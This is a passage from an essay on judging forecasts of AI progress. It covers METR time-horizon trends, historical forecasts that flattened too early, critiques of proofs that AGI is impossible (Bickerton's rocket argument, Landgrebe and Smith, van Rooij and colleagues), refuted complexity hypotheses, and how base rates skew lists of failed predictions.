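The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 undermines the exponential less than the logistic curve, because an error that affects every model by the same factor moves METR's whole line up or down without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, but the doubling time changed by less than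 10% in every version of the analysis.

As in the invented example, a large error in the level therefore changes the dates only modestly. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the dates by about five months. ErnestScribbler describes one possible error that could change the slope as well as the level. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, but he doesn't have the data to check this.

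The slope also depends on the kind of work and how reliably it must be done. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, growth continued on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

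In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside AI companies show far shorter time horizons than METR's chart, and that the gap is widening. He points out that the length of the internal research tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the popular forecasts implied.

As a rough check, METR's kind of curve can be fitted to the success rates OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. This gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. Both are small fractions of METR's working week, but the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend.

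The same calculation for 80% success gives hardly any growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. It uses only two points for each month and extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, it suggests how Naam and METR could both be right. The agents got much better at sometimes completing long research tasks, but only a little better at completing short ones dependably. If a goal requires dependable work, it makes more sense to extend the 80% figures, or stricter ones, than the 50% trend.

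### Forecasts that flattened too early or too late

In the essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists forecasts that showed a trend bending too soon. The one by Ge and colleagues comes first, followed by two sets of official projections.

Edition after edition of the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* projected that the amount of new solar power would level off or even fall a little, but the real amount kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates were wrong in a similar way. The projected rate would flatten almost at once, the real rate would keep falling, and the next projection would flatten from the new, lower point.

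Knowing that a trend must eventually reach a limit is not a reason to expect it to bend this year. Both institutions were sensible to assume a limit, because birth rates can't fall below zero and the world can use only so much solar power, but they expected the trends to bend too soon. A forecaster who has already been wrong several times in the same direction should at least ask why the bend they now predict is more likely than the last one they predicted.

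Experts also make the opposite mistake of expecting too much from a new technology. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Over roughly the same period, the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330, which was more than energy forecasters expected.

Extending a trend blindly can also go badly wrong, as it would have for airspeed after 1965. Processor clock speed is a more recent example. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, so speeds had doubled about every 2.7 years. Another twenty years at that rate would have produced processors of more than 600 gigahertz, but Intel's fastest desktop processor in 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz.

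Clock speeds stalled because of heat. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller, which kept the heat under control as speeds rose. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower it enough. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on the same chip. An engineer who knew why speeds had been rising could have seen the problem coming from the power figures, even though there was little sign of it in the speeds themselves.

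Some forecasts about AI rest on a mechanism of this kind. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. According to the post, developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, and they can't keep doing that once the share is large. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. If growth is just as fast at the end of 2027, the forecast will have been wrong.

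A mechanism can also make a trend steeper. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a study of internal Anthropic data by METR, which found that progress on the company's own index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty, and noted that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If AI use did cause most of the speed-up, exponential and logistic curves fitted to the earlier years would both be too low.

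METR also looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that might hold Anthropic back over the following twelve months. It found no major ones, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

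## Test any proof that the goal is out of reach

If somebody could prove that a goal is out of reach, nobody would need to argue about when the trend will bend. A few impossibility claims do come with a proof, or with something that looks like one. A sound proof outweighs any amount of trend data, but people often conclude more from it than it establishes. Four questions help to find out whether they have:

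1. Does the argument rule out the goal itself, or only one way of reaching it?
2. Does it require exact or complete success, when something less would count as reaching the goal?
3. Would the same reasoning rule out something that already exists, such as human learning?
4. Does it rest on an assumption that nobody has proved?

An argument can contain no mistake in its calculations and still fail because of any one of these.

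### The fuel need not reach the Moon

In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton published a calculation that seemed to show that nobody could ever send a rocket to the Moon. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke refuted it in his book *Profiles of the Future*, and *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) reproduces the passage. Bickerton reasoned that a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles (about 11.3 kilometres) per second to escape the Earth's gravity, and that a gram moving at that speed has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew of, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. So even with nothing to carry, the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, and Bickerton judged the idea "basically impossible".

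Bickerton's arithmetic is right. Clarke pointed out that a rocket needs fuel that releases a lot of energy, but the fuel doesn't have to explode violently, and kerosene burnt with liquid oxygen releases much more energy per gram than nitroglycerine. Bickerton's worse mistake was to assume that the fuel has to escape from the Earth. A rocket burns most of its fuel close to the ground, and only the payload has to escape.

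The rocket equation gives the amount of fuel. If a rocket expels its exhaust at speed *u*, and its mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns its fuel, it gains a speed of

> v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Even Bickerton's nitroglycerine passes this test. If all of its 1,500 calories per gram went into the motion of the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at about 3.5 kilometres per second. The rocket has to reach 3.18 times that speed to escape, so m₀/m₁ must be e^3.18, or about 24, which means 23 kilograms of fuel for every kilogram that escapes. This is more than Clarke's minimum of ten because the exhaust carries away more than half the energy.

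One part in 24 is about 4% of the launch mass, and that 4% has to include the engine and empty tanks as well as the payload. Engineers get around this limit by building rockets in stages and dropping each one when it is empty. Suppose two stages each supply half the speed. Each then needs a mass ratio of only √24, or about 4.9, so about 20% of the mass at ignition is left when its fuel runs out. If the empty stage makes up 8% of the mass at ignition, the other 12% continues, and after two stages about 1.5% of the launch mass is payload.

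Real rockets also lose some speed to gravity and air resistance (Shortt, 2017). The invented figure is still realistic. The Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation* puts the payload of a rocket bound for Earth orbit at less than 2% of its mass. In 1959, 33 years after Bickerton's paper, the Soviet Union used several hundred tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen to land half a ton on the Moon.

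Bickerton had ruled out a lump of explosive that launches itself off the planet, which no rocket designer had proposed. The rocket equation does impose limits, because the fuel needed grows exponentially with speed. Scientific American's *Escape from Proxima b* puts the practical limit for chemical rockets at a few tens of kilometres per second. In *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here*, the astronaut Don Pettit calculates how large a planet would have to be before no chemical rocket could leave it. He assumes the best chemical fuel in use and a rocket that is 96% fuel, which he takes to be the practical limit. His argument is much better than Bickerton's because it starts from how rockets work, but it covers only chemical rockets, and a lighter way of building them would change the answer.

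### No known path is not the same as no path

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, points out that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly that chemical rockets would or wouldn't reach the Moon, because people didn't yet know how the energy in chemical reactions compares with the energy needed to overcome the Earth's gravity. Somebody in the 1820s who said that there was no known path to the Moon would have been right, but if they had gone on to say that no path existed, they would have been wrong and nobody at the time could have shown it.

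An expert can often vouch that there is no known path to a goal, but showing that no path exists requires either checking every possible path or finding a law that rules them all out. When an expert moves from the first claim to the second, as Doctorow did in 2020, it's worth asking what they learned between making the two claims.

Brooks does the same thing himself when he compares current AI to winged aircraft and human-level intelligence to the Moon. He says a hundred years of improving the basic design of today's AI will not get us there, though he admits he held this belief first and looked for an analogy afterwards. We know winged aircraft can't reach the Moon because wings need air and the air runs out, but Brooks doesn't identify a similar limit for AI. He also says nobody knows what the technology of human-level intelligence will look like. If so, it's hard to see how he can be sure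 it won't look like an improved version of what we have.

A narrower claim is easier to defend. Sublime (2024) argues in *The AI Race* only that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, which leaves open whether other designs could work. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II but at first could play only one of the game's three factions, and only on maps it knew. Such failures are evidence about a method, but improving the method can remove them.

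### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further and argue that AGI is mathematically impossible by any route. They first made the case in a book in 2022. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restated it and answered their critics. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
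2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so their past is not a reliable guide to their future.
3. Therefore nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system, whether by writing equations or by training a computer on data.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models, so no computer will ever produce the behaviour that makes up general intelligence.

They call a system complex, rather than just complicated, if its parts depend on each other and on their context, it never settles into equilibrium, and the range of states it can be in keeps changing. It seems reasonable to grant that people are complex in this sense.

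#### Non-ergodicity

A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a process that is not ergodic with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average amount of money per player grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have an average of about $13,000, but the typical player has about 50 cents and a few very lucky players hold nearly all the money.

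The average result across players is a very poor predictor of what will happen to any one of them, but a few lines of code can simulate this gamble exactly, and the calculation above predicts how it will go. A non-ergodic process can also be easy to learn. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%, and somebody draws one coin and tosses it forever. The share of heads will settle at 20% or 80%, never at the 50% average over all coins, so the process is non-ergodic, but anyone who watches a few dozen tosses can tell which kind of coin it is.

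Landgrebe and Smith say the gamble is only a simple illustration and that real complex systems lack its regularity. That may be so, but then non-ergodicity isn't what makes a system impossible to model. They need a separate reason to think human behaviour is too irregular for a machine to learn, and their formal definitions don't include one.

#### Losing a guarantee

In machine learning, developers train a system to make few errors on a sample of data. Statistical theory guarantees that it will also make few errors on new data from the same fixed source. In life, situations keep arising that are unlike those in any sample, so the guarantee does not apply.

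This is correct, and it's a good reason to distrust an AI system in unfamiliar conditions. But a system without a guarantee may still work. As Hume showed, no one has a guarantee that the future will resemble the past, including a child who learns from a few years of experience. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so they hold that a physical object has this ability. A changing world therefore isn't enough to rule out a physical object that can do this, and the argument needs some further difference between brains and computers.

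Landgrebe and Smith also say that all of inanimate nature consists of complex systems whose behaviour mathematical models cannot capture. Taken literally, that would rule out weather forecasts, yet forecasters predict the weather usefully for several days without a complete model of the atmosphere. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist, including language models. So the dispute is about how good a partial model has to be, and the proof includes no number to compare with the goal.

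#### Simulating a brain

The standard objection is that a brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. It relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which David Deutsch proposed in 1985: a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system of finite size. (Deutsch had to imagine a quantum computer for this.)

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. First, the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Second, a simulation would need the exact equation for the brain, the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, and the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information, and nobody could measure all this. Third, a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of that brain and would not predict an open environment.

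The first two answers are good. People who say that AGI is certain because physics is computable assume something unproved, and even if they are right about the physics, they haven't shown that anybody can get the data. But Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that they don't think the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. They describe a very severe practical obstacle to copying a particular brain atom by atom, and such copying is only one route to AGI.

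The third answer sets too high a standard. A person's life is also a single history of a single brain, and people can't predict an open environment either. If a simulated engineer handled new problems as well as the original engineer, it would count as general intelligence under almost any definition, even if it was bad at forecasting the weather or the stock market.

#### Does producing a behaviour require a model of whatever first produced it?

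The fourth step has to mean that a computer can match human intelligence only by running an adequate model of the human system. If there were another way, the lack of such a model would not prevent a computer from matching human intelligence.

In general, one can produce a behaviour without modelling whatever first produced it. Aircraft fly without a model of a bird's muscles. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. As Sublime describes, AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from about 200 million games against itself, without studying any human games, and became stronger than any human. Natural selection is the clearest case, since it produced human intelligence without a model of anything.

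Landgrebe and Smith could reply that chess and Go have fixed rules while conversation and daily life do not, and that natural selection did not build a computer. Both points are fair, but they show only that these examples don't prove AGI possible. Landgrebe and Smith claim to have proved it impossible, so the burden is on them to show that open-ended situations, unlike games, can be handled only with a model of the human organism.

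They might instead use "model" more loosely, to mean any program that behaves as intelligently as a person. AGI would then require such a model, but the claim that nobody can obtain one would just restate the conclusion.

Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that machines will fail on fresh material, because they think machines can't cope with sequences of tokens that were absent from their training data. A counterexample to the literal claim appeared within three weeks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that in late October an OpenAI model refuted a central conjecture in his field. It could not have copied the proof from its training data, because no one had found one before. Landgrebe and Smith may mean sequences very unlike the training data, but then they need to say how unlike. They also cite flawed benchmarks, though they rightly add that a bad test can't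 prove a capability impossible.

### A theorem about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can find a program with human-like behaviour by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They agree that such a program exists, because they accept that human thought is a form of computation.

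Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size *n*. For a problem of size 100, a method that needs *n*³ steps takes a million, which a computer can do in an instant. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes more than 10³⁰, which is too many to be practical.

#### How the proof works

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution, D, of situations paired with what people do in them. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program, A, no larger than her computer's memory, such that

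> Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set a person might show in situation *s*, and ε is a small margin. The program only has to pick a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would, and her method only has to find such a program some of the time.

The proof that this is intractable uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1. It is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and it has to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

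If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, a solver could run it on the puzzle's strings and test the resulting program on new ones. The labels must be predictable if the program did better than chance, and almost certainly aren't if repeated attempts all failed. This would solve the puzzle quickly, so if the puzzle is intractable, the method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, and that AGI is not inevitable.

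#### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that D changes meaning during the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program could generate, including the puzzle's strings. A method that learns human behaviour might not work on those strings. The solver then could not use it to solve the puzzle, and there would be no contradiction.

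So the theorem shows that no fast method can learn every learnable pattern, which computer scientists had essentially known since the 1980s. Some patterns are hard to learn by design, such as the output of a good encryption scheme, which nobody can predict without the key. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players choose moves that follow the rules. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns.

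Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out things that exist. The proof doesn't depend on D being about people. If "situation" were changed to "photograph" and "behaviour" to "label", it would prove that no machine can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. Machines have done that since 2012. The reasoning would even prove that no machine can learn to sort images by whether their average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

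Human children are another counterexample. They learn human-like behaviour in a few years from a limited number of examples, and van Rooij and colleagues accept that their brains do it by computation. Evolution has prepared children to learn some things easily, but machine learning systems also start with built-in tendencies, called inductive biases. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to images. Nobody knows whether engineers will find a starting point as good as a child's, but the theorem doesn't show that they can't.

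The proof requires a method that does slightly better than guessing for every distribution, but AGI would need only a method that works for ours. Current systems seem to beat guessing by that small margin in ordinary situations, since chatbots often give an answer that a person might have given, while almost no random string of letters is a sensible answer to a question. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even this low standard, but they infer this mainly from the theorem. They could also say that the standard applies as situations become more complex without limit, but people can't handle unlimited complexity either, so AGI wouldn't have to.

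The theorem also depends on an unproved assumption. Calling an NP-hard problem intractable assumes that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have answers that are quick to check but no quick method of solution. The proof needs a slightly stronger version that also covers methods that use randomness. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, including the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The assumption is probably true, so the change in D is the more serious problem.

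Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. To repair the theorem, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically, show that this particular pattern is hard to learn, and account for inductive biases. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has proved AGI inevitable. They are right that showing AGI is possible isn't enough to show it is inevitable, but this doesn't support the claim that it will never arrive.

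Proofs about all possible methods often rest on an unwarranted assumption about those methods. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) say that a published paper claiming to settle P versus NP makes such an assumption about every possible algorithm for a famous logic problem.

### When an assumption turns out to be false

Some researchers state their unproved assumptions openly, which makes it easier to see what happens if one is false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, about a problem called 3-SAT. Each instance of the problem is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find out whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but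 if ETH is true, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted ETH. Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time of roughly

> 2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*. OpenAI supplied a proof that a computer had checked, Anthropic published its own refutation, and within days other researchers had posted simpler proofs.

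The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If C is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent falls to half of *n* only when there are about 10⁷⁷ variables. Fortnow expects the algorithm will never beat the methods people already use in practice. So the claim that every method needs exponential time was false, but it may still be true that nobody will soon solve large, difficult cases quickly.

#### Results that lost their support

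For years, researchers had proved theorems of the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". One is about cliques, groups of people who all know each other. If ETH is true, the time needed to find a clique of *k* people among *n* grows about as fast as the time needed to try every group of *k*.

These theorems are still correct, but they no longer show that the problems are hard. If A implies B and A is false, B may be true or false. Fortnow makes this point about the consequences of ETH and adds that the new algorithm gives no faster way to solve some other famous problems. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of *n* cities, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. The new algorithm could solve it after a translation into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that this would be no faster.

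Some hardness claims do fall together. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious improvement on trying every trio takes about *n*² steps, and researchers conjectured that no method could use a smaller power of *n*. William Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, says that 15 to 20 other problems are equivalent to this one, so that a faster method for any of them yields a faster method for all. Anthropic found a method for 3SUM that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps, which disproved the conjecture for the whole group at once. (For a list of a million numbers, the saving is about 1%, if we ignore constant factors.)

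When someone refutes an assumption, any result equivalent to it is also false. A result that only followed from the assumption may still be true, but it needs new support.

People had believed in ETH mainly because many able researchers had looked for a faster algorithm without finding one, so in effect they were extrapolating from a record of failure. Two years earlier, Gasarch had listed these failed searches as a reason to believe ETH, while noting that they were not mathematical evidence. He now suggests a weaker hypothesis, that for some *c* between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(nᶜ) steps. It is compatible with everything known so far, as ETH was until October.

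### Limits that have held

Some impossibility claims have withstood every attempt to disprove them. Inventors have tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, one that would do useful work forever without a supply of energy. They can't succeed, because energy is conserved. This law applies to gravity, magnetism and every other known force, so no arrangement of weights or magnets can make such a machine work.

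Conservation of energy has far better support than ETH had, though it is not a purely mathematical truth. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether published a proof that energy is conserved in any system whose laws, written in a standard form, stay the same over time. The law has also led to successful predictions. When energy seemed to disappear in a kind of radioactive decay, Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle was carrying it away, and physicists detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. The law was correct when Bickerton relied on it, but he was wrong about which part of a rocket had to receive the energy.

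The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable needs no evidence from physics. In its usual modern form, Alan Turing's 1936 result is that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, that reads the text of any program *p* and uses H to find out whether *p* stops when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

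The proof covers every program anyone could write, on a computer of any speed, because D does the opposite of H's output. But it only rules out an H that is right about every program. Engineers routinely prove that particular programs stop, and nobody has shown that people can judge every program correctly, so the result is no obstacle to a machine as intelligent as a person.

Mathematicians long suspected that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler could divide every angle into three equal parts. Gasarch notes, drawing on a book by David Richeson, that they had no proof and no idea what one would look like. Pierre Wantzel found a proof in 1837. A compass and ruler can produce only lengths calculable with arithmetic and repeated square roots. Trisecting a 60° angle requires constructing a length *x* that satisfies 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, and no combination of arithmetic and square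 roots solves that equation.

Each of these results has a precise scope:

| Nobody can | People can |
|---|---|
| Build a machine that does work forever without a supply of energy | Run a machine for a very long time on sunlight or flowing water |
| Write a program that tells whether any program at all will stop | Prove that many particular programs will stop |
| Trisect every angle with a compass and unmarked ruler | Trisect it with a marked ruler, or get as close as they like without one |

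A proof can also stop a decades-long trend. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen cut the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Researchers had reduced it to 2.376 by 1990, then made only tiny improvements until OpenAI reached 2.25 in October 2026. Nobody could have predicted from that record alone how long the next advance would take.

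In November, as Computational Complexity reports, OpenAI proved that any method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The exponent for such methods therefore can't fall any further. Methods that work directly on the bits of the numbers might still do better, since the proof doesn't cover them.

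## Look up how earlier claims of this sort turned out

Most claims about progress come with no proof either way. The next best evidence is how similar claims turned out. Forecasters summarise this as a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation works nine times in ten is quoting a base rate. Claims that something will never happen, or certainly will, are harder to count than operations because nobody keeps a complete record of them and people mostly remember the ones that proved embarrassingly wrong.

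### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Arthur C. Clarke, who refuted Bickerton's rocket calculation, collected many such mistakes and sorted them into two groups. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't see that they point to an "inescapable conclusion" (Clarke's 1962 chapter, in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*, 2017). In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts, but vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't admit that they might exist.

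Clarke's best-known example of a failure of nerve is Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer who wrote about flying machines just before the Wright brothers flew. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Newcomb (1906) begins with the argument that people will surely fly, since they have surpassed the animals at everything else and a little bird can fly. He replies that anyone who draws conclusions from past successes should remember the conditions those successes depended on. He thought flight had to wait for "progress of a different kind", a great discovery rather than a great invention.

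Newcomb's main reason was a scaling law. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so he reasoned that the smallest machine should succeed first. Futility Closet's *Down to Earth* (2009) quotes a September 1901 article in which he predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

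The scaling law is correct, but it is a much smaller obstacle than Newcomb thought. Lift also grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can carry its own weight by flying about 41% faster. Newcomb knew that speed helped, but he objected that nobody had shown how a machine held up by speed could stop without falling "a dead mass". Yet the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s and usually landed on his feet. Clarke calls this a failure of nerve because the facts were available. Today in Science History dates one of Newcomb's articles on the subject to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights' first powered flight.

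Newcomb's claim was narrower than its reputation. He wrote that no combination of *known* substances, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances, and he considered this about as well demonstrated as any physical fact. But he allowed for new discoveries. In the October 1903 article he thought it "quite likely" that people in the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry them between continents faster than a bird. In the 1906 book he weakened this to "not impossible". A few years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his sentence about known substances but introduced it by saying that he had branded the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity".

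Clarke's example of a failure of imagination is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies but never their chemical composition. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) gives the passage in English. The original French is slightly stronger, adding that nobody could study this composition "by any means". Comte reasoned that people can observe the stars only by sight, so they can never learn anything about them that sight doesn't reveal.

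His premise was right, but people still learned the composition of the stars by looking. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, but nobody knew what caused them. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element has its own pattern of lines. Comte had underestimated how much information light carries. Comte also said, in the same sentence as his claim about the stars, that people could know even less about any creatures living on these bodies. Few people who quote him mention this second claim, which nobody has disproved.

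A forecaster can guard against a failure of nerve by asking people who work on the problem whether the necessary pieces already exist, as Newcomb could have asked somebody who flew gliders. No similar check exists for a failure of imagination, because nobody can list undiscovered facts. The mere possibility of a discovery is also weak evidence that a goal can be reached, since it applies equally to every goal, including perpetual motion.

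Clarke ended his chapter on nerve with an inevitability claim of his own, that anything theoretically possible will be achieved in practice if people want it enough. It's hard to see how this could turn out false, because Clarke could explain any failure to achieve something possible by saying that people didn't want it enough.

### Inevitability claims that failed

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He had some reason for optimism, since he had helped build one of the first programs that proved theorems in logic. But in 1985 no machine could clean a house or run a company.

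Simon was predicting what machines would be able to do. He expected people to keep working at whatever they did relatively best, so people who remember his sentence as a failed forecast of mass unemployment are mistaken.

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, reports the remark as a different claim, that AI would automate away all radiology jobs by 2021.

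Even the ten years have now passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton explaining in June 2026 that he had not expected cheaper readings to lead hospitals to do more scans. He also said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. Hinton's bridging premise was that a machine which reads scans well enough can replace a radiologist, and it failed because most radiologists do more than read scans.

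A similar prediction failed in physics. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Hydrogen bombs had already shown that fusion could release enormous energy, and fission had gone from a laboratory discovery to a working reactor in four years. But holding a gas at many millions of degrees turned out to be far harder than building a fission reactor. It took until December 2022 for a laboratory experiment to get more energy out of fusion fuel than the lasers had delivered to it, and that was still a long way from a power station.

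Some forecasts come true long after their deadline. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. How to score this forecast depends on what the score is for. The forecast would have badly misled somebody planning for 1967, but it would also have been wrong to tell Simon that a computer would *never* be champion.

### Why lists of famous errors prove little

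Clarke derived a law from cases like Newcomb's, that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is "very probably wrong". This is a claim about how often such statements are wrong, and Clarke's examples can't support it because he chose only statements that had turned out to be wrong.

Suppose experts make 1,000 claims that something can't be done, and 950 of the claims are right. A writer looking for good stories finds 40 of the 50 wrong claims and only two of the right ones. In the writer's book, 40 of the 42 claims, or about 95%, are wrong, even though only 5% of the original 1,000 were.

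Correct claims of impossibility make dull stories. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, or solutions to three ancient geometry problems that people had been trying to solve with a compass and ruler. It was right about all four. Newcomb correctly cited the same three problems in his chapter on flight as examples of goals that are out of reach.

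Writers can also lengthen a list of errors by reading claims ungenerously. In December 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket able to hit a city was "impossible for many years". Clarke counts this among the failures of nerve. But the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, about twelve years later, which might well count as "many years".

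The date of the count also distorts the record. Events can refute a claim that something will never happen, but only a proof can confirm it. So a list of "never" claims that events have settled includes only mistakes, even if most "never" claims are sensible. Until AGI arrives, every prediction that it will come by a certain date has either failed or is still open, so the record contains no successes even if one of the open predictions is exactly right.

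Lists of failed inevitability claims are no better as evidence. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Only one of the five predictions settled by August 2026 had come true. Loud predictions are probably bolder than average, so this shows little about forecasts in general. Bouchard argued in October 2025 that several failed predictions, including Hinton's and some about self-driving cars, were a reason to doubt that AGI would arrive soon.

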